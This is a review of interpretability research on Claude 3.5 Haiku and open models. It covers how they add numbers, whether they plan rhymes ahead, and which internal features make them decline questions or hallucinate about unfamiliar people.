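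Another path has intermediate precision. The results combine in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. An estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to identify 95, because the nearest alternatives are 85 and 105. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so this method doesn't require carrying a 1.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This textbook method differs from the one they had traced. They also traced the "95" in that conversation and found the same set of features as on the shorter prompt, so the different wording had not made Haiku switch to the textbook method. Their explanation is that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process.

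The interventions largely support the division into paths. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a last digit of 6 or 9, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, but the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact. Reversing the rough-magnitude features produced the opposite pattern. Reversing the "_6 + _9" features spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers, as if it still had the estimate but had lost the last digit.

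With the "ends in 6" features reversed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

The smaller model, 18L, has similar families of addition features, but they are less precise. The researchers suggest this may explain why it answers 98.6% of the two-digit sums correctly, while Haiku answers 100%. In this case, the larger model was, if anything, easier to interpret.

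### Why does the circuit need a lookup step?

Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. A feature that reads the two numbers directly can't respond to every pair of numbers that has the same sum.

A feature's preactivation (its value before the threshold) adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second. Write this as $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$. It follows that

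$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, as a "sum is 5" feature should be. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be above it too. The feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have the wrong sum. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

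A lookup feature avoids the problem by covering only one combination. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then take input from "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and the other combinations that end in 5. The researchers confirmed these connections in the global weights, which don't depend on any single prompt. When they restricted the weights to features active on two-digit sums, most of the connections made arithmetical sense. They also found that almost no features represent the complete answer until the last layers.

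### The same addition features in citations and tables

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, the earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so Haiku has to predict an end at about minute 45. In a business table, monthly costs rise by about $9,000 from $26,880, and the next figure begins with 35.

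The case examined most closely is a journal citation. It gives volume 36 of *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is its number plus 1959. Adding 36 and 1959 requires the same last-digit step as 36 + 59. The graph contains five recognisable features from the simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

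In the citation example, the researchers also suppressed the "_6 + _9" features. This had only a weak direct effect on the answer, but the effect through later features was enough to change Haiku's prediction. When they replaced these features with "_9 + _9" features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the last digit comes from 9 + 9. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the same step for sums and citations. For the two tables, they report only that the feature is active where it would be useful.

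Haiku can also use the result of a sum without writing it down. On the prompt `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, it correctly answers 27. The graph shows that the "4 + 5" features promote the answer "9", as they would for a simple sum. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, these features also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate step. The researchers don't know how Haiku recognises in each of these settings that it should add, or how it selects the numbers.

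### A known mechanism in GPT-2

Researchers can check a graph more directly when other work has already described some of the mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with a comparison task in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

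Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and drew a graph for this one prompt. It then measured how strongly the most influential features promote each possible year, using about a hundred versions of the prompt with different starting years.

The graph contained features for large numbers. Some are active before larger values in prices and percentages as well as in dates, so even this small, early model reuses number features across contexts. But the mechanism looked less tidy than in the earlier study. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promotes numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Another feature affects the output only for starting years between 06 and 14, and a third only for 11. One influential feature promotes small numbers, which is wrong for this task.

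An unexpected feature also promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is most active before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites. If that is right, GPT-2 reuses this feature for odd and even numbers, although this doesn't help it predict a later year.

Goodfire compares the narrow features to the heuristics in Haiku's addition graph, but cautions that it selected all of these features from a single prompt and that studying many prompts might have produced a cleaner circuit. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the narrowness comes from the transcoder, because its training favours having few features active on each token, and very specific features are rarely active. If they are right, some of Haiku's lookup features may also be more specific than the mechanism they represent.

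### Do sparse features break up a helix?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe addition quite differently. They studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and began with the vectors that represent numbers. They found that the vector for a number $a$ is close to a fixed linear combination of these terms:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

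The first term places the numbers along a line. Each sine and cosine pair places them around a circle, with positions repeating every $T$ numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the researchers call the structure a generalised helix.

A model can add numbers on such circles by adding their angles. On the circle with $T = 10$, the number 36 is at 6 tenths of a turn and 59 is at 9 tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which is the position of all numbers ending in 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, the angles add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small models.

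To test the helix representation in GPT-J, researchers ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's internal vector with the helix version of the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The helix fit less well for some other tasks, including integer division, so the models may also represent numbers in other ways.

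Attribution graphs of addition don't contain a helix. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it may correctly show the "_6 + _9" step without showing that "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _9" are neighbouring cases of a single rule. These limits matter for Lindsey and colleagues' claim that Haiku has memorised the addition table for single digits, because a model that rotates a circle would instead be applying one operation to all hundred combinations.

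Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary. Their last-digit and magnitude paths look like high- and low-precision versions of the Clock algorithm, and some of their features have plots similar to those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons. But they also found important features that the circles can't describe, such as one for numbers beginning with 9. They take this as a sign that the helix is itself an approximation.

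Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that about half of the active features in late layers closely match a single neuron in the model itself. Only these features reliably reappear when the transcoder is retrained. A lookup feature that matches a neuron is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder than one that doesn't.

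*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) adds evidence for a separate last-digit path. In Llama 3 8B, it finds largely distinct groups of neurons for the different digits of the answer. Under a strict membership criterion, the groups overlap by less than 2%.

But the parallelogram constraint may be less important in Llama than in Haiku. Each Llama neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. One sum can test whether the total is above 4.5 and the other whether it is below 5.5, so a single neuron can pick out a total of 5. A standard transcoder feature uses only one weighted sum and can't do this. Graphs of Llama could therefore contain lookup steps that the model doesn't need.

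The best evidence from open models that arithmetic is reused comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which starts from the geometry of the model's representations. When Llama 3.1 8B is asked "what month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six steps around it. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours.

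To show this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of such transfers, the model produced the expected total, such as 14, or that total plus 100. It never produced a month. Copying the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February". Transfers into month questions worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

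They traced the shared step to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. These neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. None of the periods they identified is 12, the period months would require. The researchers found the reuse and the circular geometry together by comparing sums, months, weekdays and hours over thousands of prompts, whereas the Haiku study followed one lookup feature from its use in a sum to its use in a citation.

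## Do the models plan ahead, and does planning need a larger model?

In some poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme word for a line before it writes the line, then leads up to that word. Researchers have not yet found both of these steps in any open model. Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters can prepare for the word after the next one, but in couplets they show little sign of writing towards the rhyme. Planning generally improves with size, but size doesn't fully explain it. One Gemma model with 27 billion parameters uses the rhyme from the same position as Haiku, while a Llama model with 70 billion doesn't.

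### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku could have improvised this line, writing something plausible and choosing a rhyme only at the last word, or planned it by choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads there. The researchers expected improvisation because models are trained to predict one token at a time.

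The graph for "rabbit" suggested that Haiku planned ahead. Important features were active at the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features promoted the output features for that word.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem. They repeated this at each token position, and only the intervention at the newline changed the last word. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so suppressing them elsewhere unsurprisingly had no effect. Injecting "green" elsewhere also had no effect, which is more informative because it suggests that Haiku takes the planned word from that one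 position.

The planned ending also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promote comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the middle of the line to fit the other candidate and wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit". They resampled the whole line 500 times per experiment and found that Haiku restructured it to reach the new ending.

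They then injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The line leads naturally to "green" but no longer rhymes with the first. The 70% figure may be slightly too high, because one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

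This test shows that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers plant at the newline. It doesn't show how often Haiku chooses such a word itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. If missing features are the reason, Haiku could be planning nearly every rhyme.

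### What counts as planning?

Hanna and Ameisen turned the Haiku result into a definition that researchers can test on other models. They say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later, at least one token beyond the next.
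- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

In the carrot poem, the "rabbit" features meet the first condition by leading to "rabbit" and the second by leading to "like a starving".

Many earlier studies used a weaker standard. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict a model's later words from its current internal activity, and took success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could predict the future output even of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

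They demonstrate the problem by giving several models the first sentence of a short story and asking for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. Probes predicted the animal fairly well in some models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers then replaced all the internal activity at the prompt's last token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The probes had therefore found information that had little influence on the choice, at least at that position.

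The second condition rules out some cases where the representation does affect the output. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and that representation may cause it to say "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write "is" first regardless of which city was the capital, so it has not prepared for "Austin".

### One word ahead in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen first tested whether models plan one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs information about the noun that follows. They had Claude 4 Sonnet generate descriptions of professions and objects, then filtered them by hand and rewrote some. This left 458 descriptions, 105 of which call for "an". They tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on these descriptions.

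All the models produced "a" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Only the models with at least 14B parameters did as well on "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

The size at which models succeed depends on the task. In a second test, models completed sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the verb has to agree with the number that follows. The 8B model was already perfect on cases that required "is". Smaller models calculated the number correctly but failed to prepare for it when choosing the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog". In a similar Spanish test with "el" and "la", no model produced the less common article, "la", in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and the graphs contained few features for the planned noun.

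In the graph for the accountant prompt, Qwen3 14B has features for "accountant" at the word "is", and these activate features that promote "an". To test whether such features matter, the researchers set them to zero on prompts a model had answered correctly, and to five times their usual activation on prompts it had answered incorrectly. When "an" was correct, zeroing made it less likely and boosting made it much more likely. Neither had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models choose by default. Boosting random features did not help.

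The planned noun influences the article mostly through intermediate features, as the graph shows. Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features happen to raise the score of "an" directly, by repeating the experiment with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker.

Boosting also worked on the 4B and 8B models. Hanna and Ameisen call these models' planning mechanisms "nascent" because the connection from noun to article exists, but the models often fail to activate the noun features in time. When these models wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer active features for the planned noun than when they succeeded. The 14B model had many of these features active in both cases, while the smallest models rarely had any.

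This meets both conditions, but the planning is very modest. The model prepares a single function word, and the noun follows immediately. A critic could say the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that "is 1" is much harder to explain that way. Even so, we can't infer much from this result about whether a model can maintain a goal while it writes a whole line.

### Couplets in Qwen3

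To test longer planning, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each model then wrote a second line. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if near rhymes such as "craze" and "page" count.

Their graphs show how the larger models find the rhyme. The model begins the second line with little planning. A few tokens before that line ends, features that represent being near the end of a line become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line. Attention then carries the rhyming sound forward, which makes a suitable word more likely. In one couplet by the 14B model, "stayed" at the end of the first line leads to "laid" at the end of the second. On couplets that the models had always rhymed, suppressing the features for a line's approaching end reduced rhyming to below 20% in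 all but the smallest model.

To look for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyming sound at the end of the first line, inserted those from another couplet, and let the model write the second line. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but the test is less demanding than the one on Haiku. The features at the end of the first line represent the sound of a word already there, and changing them may simply change which sound the model tries to match. A model that improvises its rhymes would respond in the same way.

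They tested backward planning by removing the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then having the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned the steered line around the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original. But it produced the new rhyme equally often after both. Without steering, it completed nearly 60% of the steered lines with the original rhyme.

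Hanna and Ameisen state this result more strongly in some places than in others. They write in the abstract that large models "seldom plan far ahead", and in the introduction that even large models "do not engage in backward planning". In the results section, they report only "a lack of strong backward planning". The last version fits the evidence best. Steering did change the middle of the line in the 8B and 14B models, by more than random sampling would, and the larger models did slightly better on the backward test. The test could also easily miss a weak effect, because the rule for finding rhyming features missed many of them, and heavy steering may hide the small advantage that a well-prepared line provides.

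A few of the 14B model's graphs contain features closer to Haiku's "rabbit" features, such as a "say night" feature that is active before the model writes "in the night". The researchers collected such features and used them to steer models that were continuing sentences from children's stories. Sometimes the models wrote a phrase that led up to the target word, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even the 14B model produced the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context in only 10% of cases. Larger models adapted the context more often, which is consistent with planning that starts with short phrases and extends further ahead as models get larger.

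### Do other open models plan their rhymes?

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt used on Haiku to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers looked for features that promote a later word. Suppressing those features also had to change the next token and the words in between, and remove the later word. No features met these conditions. The features that promote "habit" began to matter only at the last word, so Gemma seems to have improvised.

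The same model did meet the paper's criteria for planning on some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list by the second item of each pair, a feature promoting a later "1" affected whether it wrote a comma or closed the bracket. Some of these cases are less convincing. In one, the supposed plan for a "2" in a mathematical formula starts in the model's first layer, at the word "find". The model can hardly have worked out the formula by then, so suppressing the feature may have disturbed the answer in some other way.

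*What's the plan?* provides the main evidence that planning does not need a large model. It covers 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and its method needs no transcoder. For each pair of rhyme sounds, the researchers averaged a model's internal activity separately over lines ending in each sound. They then added the difference between the two averages to the model's activity at a single token while it read a new first line. When they did this at the last word of the line, every model shifted towards the new rhyme, and most produced it about as often as they normally rhyme.

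The researchers tested backward planning by removing the last word of a finished second line and deleting the first line, so that nothing indicated a rhyme. Every model still supplied a last word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the models supplied a word with the new sound at similar rates. For example, Gemma 2 9B had continued a line beginning "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing". Steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "bathed in a golden light". The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal, though weaker in small models.

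This seems to contradict the couplet results, even though both studies include Qwen3 models. They disagree partly because they test backward planning differently. *What's the plan?* requires a line to lead to its rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen require the steered line to suit the new rhyme better than the original line does, which is harder. The easier test may pick up meaning as well as sound. Lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" share a subject, so steering towards that rhyme may make a model write about light, and "light" then fits at the end without any plan.

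In *What's the plan?*, researchers also steered 23 models at the end of a question towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye". All 23 then used "a" more often and "an" less often. This suggests that even the small models can choose an article to suit a noun if researchers supply a strong enough representation of it. It fits the finding that boosting the noun features helped Qwen3 4B and 8B.

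Haiku's plans were for particular words, however, and steering the open models that precisely worked poorly. The researchers steered Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B at the newline towards one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in the 9B model and 50% in the 27B model. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

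### Which models use the line break?

Haiku planned its rhyme at the newline after the first line. *What's the plan?* found that steering there had strong effects only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 2 9B has a feature that behaves like the one in Haiku. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the newline.

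Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, extended the search to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied the internal activity at one token from the second run into the first and counted how often the model took up the second line's rhyme. These are the results for the two largest models in each family when they copied the activity at all layers:

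| Model | New rhyme after copying the last word | New rhyme after copying the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma 3 27B is the only model whose rhyme depends much on the newline. In its early layers, the last word controls the rhyme. Around layer 30, attention moves the rhyme information to the newline, which controls the rhyme in later layers. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Each percentage is based on only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Gemma 3 27B's 67% is far outside the range of the other models.

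Their probes could also predict the rhyme word from the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, although these models hardly use the rhyme information at that position. A study that relied only on probes would have concluded that all three families plan at the newline. This is a clear example of the problem that Hanna and Ameisen raise.

The table measures only where a model gets its rhyme, so Gemma 3 27B might still store the rhyme at the newline, ignore it for most of the line, and look it up at the end. Better evidence for backward planning comes from an experiment in *What's the plan?* that blocked this model's attention to the last word, the newline or both. With access to only one of these tokens, Gemma could still rhyme and lead up to the rhyme fairly well, but it led up to the rhyme most reliably when it could attend to both. Gemma therefore doesn't depend on the newline alone,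 whereas Haiku seemed to in the carrot poem.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the steering test from Haiku on four small open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters), using cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). He injected a word's feature at the newline and let the model write the whole line. On Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match it. In one typical line, the model started with "Around" and still ended on the poem's original rhyme. In Haiku, by contrast, injecting "green" at the newline changed the end of the line.

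Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, not from an attribution graph, so he could have missed features that represent a plan. He therefore also replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activity at the newline with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. The model adopted the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, so any plan this model has isn't at the newline.

### Why might Haiku and Qwen3 differ?

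Model size has more evidence behind it than the other explanations. Within Qwen3, larger models prepare articles and verbs more reliably. Within Gemma 3, the newline has no effect on the rhyme at 12 billion parameters but a large effect at 27 billion. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma 2 9B uses the newline while the similarly sized Gemma 3 12B doesn't, and the much larger Llama 3 70B hardly does. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, so we can't tell where it falls on these trends.

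Some of the difference could come from training. In *What's the plan?*, instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues similarly found that the base version of Gemma 2 2B did worse on the programming tasks that involved planning. Results for Qwen3 were mixed, with the base models slightly better at choosing "an" and the tuned models much better at choosing "is". Instruction tuning can't explain why some Gemma models use the newline, because their base versions do too.

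Hanna and Ameisen suggest a more specific cause. In pretraining, a model always continues from the correct previous word, even if it would have predicted a different one, so it never has to finish a sentence that it started badly. In reinforcement learning on its own writing, the model has to continue from the words it produced, which might encourage planning. No one has tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without reinforcement learning.

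The dictionaries also differ, since Haiku's is a CLT and Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders. Their transcoders split a rhyme such as "-ayed" into separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe similar splitting in other graphs, where features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" together promote a rhyme for "bent". They don't know whether the models work this way or the transcoders create the split. Splitting makes a rhyme harder to steer cleanly, so it could have weakened the couplet results. It can't explain why the newline has so little effect in Qwen3, because Ma and Rui found the same thing without a transcoder. No one has repeated the couplet experiment on the larger Qwen3 models with a CLT.

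The choice of examples may exaggerate the contrast, because the carrot poem is one published success and the Qwen3 results are averages over many couplets. The 25 random poems only partly correct for this, since the researchers supplied the plan. A fair comparison would test both models on the same first lines, but only Anthropic can run them on Haiku.

Outside researchers could instead look more closely at Gemma 3 27B, the open model whose use of the newline most resembles Haiku's. Google DeepMind has published per-layer transcoders for it. Researchers could use these to check whether features for particular words, like Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit", are active at the newline, and whether suppressing them changes the middle of the line.

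## What makes the models refuse a request or admit ignorance?

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default when a user asks about a person, and answers only if features for a familiar person or topic suppress that default. When a request is harmful, features for particular dangers activate general "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal. Open models also have features that separate known from unknown people and features that control refusals, but researchers found most of them without attribution graphs.

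Haiku learned to decline to answer during finetuning. When Lindsey and colleagues gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a text predictor, since the name of a sport usually follows such a phrase. When they asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

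### Declining by default

In the graph for the start of this apology, two paths compete. One runs through sports features and promotes the name of a sport. The other, which is stronger, runs through "can't answer" features, which are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information. These "can't answer" features are activated directly by features that respond to almost any exchange between a human and an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku declines by default in a chat.

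"Unknown name" features also promote the apology. They receive input from the tokens of the name and from a general feature for first names, so Haiku seems to treat any name as unfamiliar until other features indicate otherwise. The label "unknown name" is based on the features' role in the graph, because the texts that activate them show only that they respond to last names.

For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Michael Jordan. Features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, and all of these suppress the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features were 10% as active as on the Batkin prompt, and the "unknown name" features were 4% as active. Haiku answered "Basketball" with a probability of 99.9%.

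In this circuit, Haiku doesn't have to detect that it lacks information about Batkin. It declines because nothing suppresses the default.

### Turning the default off and on

If the circuit works this way, activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt should make Haiku invent an answer. It did. These are the results of all six interventions on the two prompts, with strengths as multiples of the features' normal activation:

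| Question about | Features changed | Strength | Haiku's most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | | Start of an apology, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" | 5× | "Chess", 51% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" | −10× | "Chess", 39% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" | −20× | "Chess", 88% |
| Jordan | None | | "Basketball", 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" | 20× | Start of an apology, 54% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" | −20× | Words such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified", 91% |
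| Jordan | "Unknown name" | 20× | "Basketball", 99% |

In all three Batkin experiments, the model guessed instead of apologizing. In the first, the "can't answer" features also fell to 32% of their original activity, as expected from the graph.

The Jordan experiments fit less well. Boosting the "unknown name" features never produced a refusal, even at strengths that broke the model's output. Suppressing the "known answer" features raised the activity of "can't answer" to three times its level on the Batkin prompt, but Haiku still didn't apologise. Lindsey and colleagues interpret the outputs "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" as expressions of uncertainty, which is plausible, but the output "Playoffs" doesn't express uncertainty.

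The strengths are also much higher than the −2× that was enough to remove "Texas" from the Dallas prompt. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Effects at such strengths are weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary prompts, so the default is better supported than any one of its parts.

### A paper that Karpathy did not write

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations that nobody induced. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, an author of the *Biology* paper, it said it could not confidently name one.

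On the Batson prompt, the "known answer" features were inactive. When the researchers activated them at 5 times their normal level, Haiku called Batson a researcher with several papers but still wouldn't cite a title. At 15 times, it described him as an American author and invented a book on business ethics called "The Batson Principle".

On the Karpathy prompt, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised the name, which suppressed its default refusal to answer even though it couldn't recall his papers. When they strongly suppressed these features, Haiku's output became an apology and a request for more context. It still included the claim that Karpathy had written many influential papers, so the intervention had not simply removed the information about who he is.

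This is a good explanation of how someone's fame could lead to a false answer, but it is incomplete. The "known answer" features were also active on the Batkin prompt, at 28% of their level on the Jordan prompt, and Haiku still declined to answer. Weak activity in these features therefore can't be enough to cause a hallucination, and something else must help determine when Haiku answers instead of declining by default. The study covers only one natural error, and Haiku's other hallucinations may have different causes.

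### Do open models recognise what they know?

Researchers had found part of this mechanism in Gemma before the Haiku study. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's activity that indicate whether it can recall facts about an athlete, a film or another entity. Steering along these directions made the chat model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent details about ones it didn't.

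The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so finetuning probably adapted an existing distinction between known and unknown entities. Ferrando's team also found that the unknown-entity directions disrupt the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. The Haiku graphs could not have revealed this effect because they treat attention patterns as fixed. However, they link the distinction to a default refusal to answer, a connection Ferrando's team had not traced.

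*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* repeated the search with transcoders and in more than one language. It found shared entity features in layers 4 to 10, with the most in layer 10, close to the layer 9 peak that Ferrando and colleagues found. In Arabic, Gemma confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the entity features still works even though this answer is wrong. As in the Karpathy case, the features seem to track whether the model has an answer about an entity, not whether that answer is correct.

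*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found features in Gemma 2 that may be counterparts to Haiku's "can't answer" features, because they respond to similar situations. The paper compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 using a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models at once to see which features they share. Some features specific to the chat version respond to false information from the user or to missing information. The crosscoder doesn't show whether these features are active by default or whether features for known entities suppress them.

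The most extensive open study suggests that many models have the opposite tendency to Haiku. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. For each question $x$, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer, $z_{c^*}$, and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin an admission such as "I don't know", $z_{a^*}$:

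$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases. Because the residual stream is a running total, the researchers could split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP layers.

They attached an adjustable gate to every component to find the ones that matter. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing all the gates open and then, separately, all closed. They counted a component as part of the circuit if its gate resisted the push. About 5% of components met this criterion in the median model.

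The components that promote answering act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the result. The margin in favor of answering was usually lower on unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about what they couldn't answer. But it was still positive for 27% of those questions on average, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

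Nguyen and colleagues also found that amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, while amplifying the abstaining components even a thousandfold hardly reduced unsupported answers. Haiku has a milder version of this asymmetry. Amplifying its "known answer" features 5× made it guess about Batkin, but its "can't answer" features had to be amplified 20× before an apology became the most likely response about Jordan.

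Haiku and the open models were tested on different kinds of questions, so the results don't show that Haiku declines by default and open models answer by default. Nguyen's team used questions with no definitive answer, reading passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a document missing, none of which depends mainly on an unfamiliar name, as the Batkin question does. Haiku's graph also contains sports features that promote an answer about Batkin, but the default to decline outweighs them. A study of whole attention heads and MLP layers can't show whether one group of features inside them suppresses another. The same kind of competition could occur in all these models, with finetuning strengthening Haiku's tendency to decline.

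Features may not be the best way to detect this competition. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained directly on Gemma 2's residual stream could outperform autoencoder features at identifying answerable questions.

### From a specific danger to a refusal

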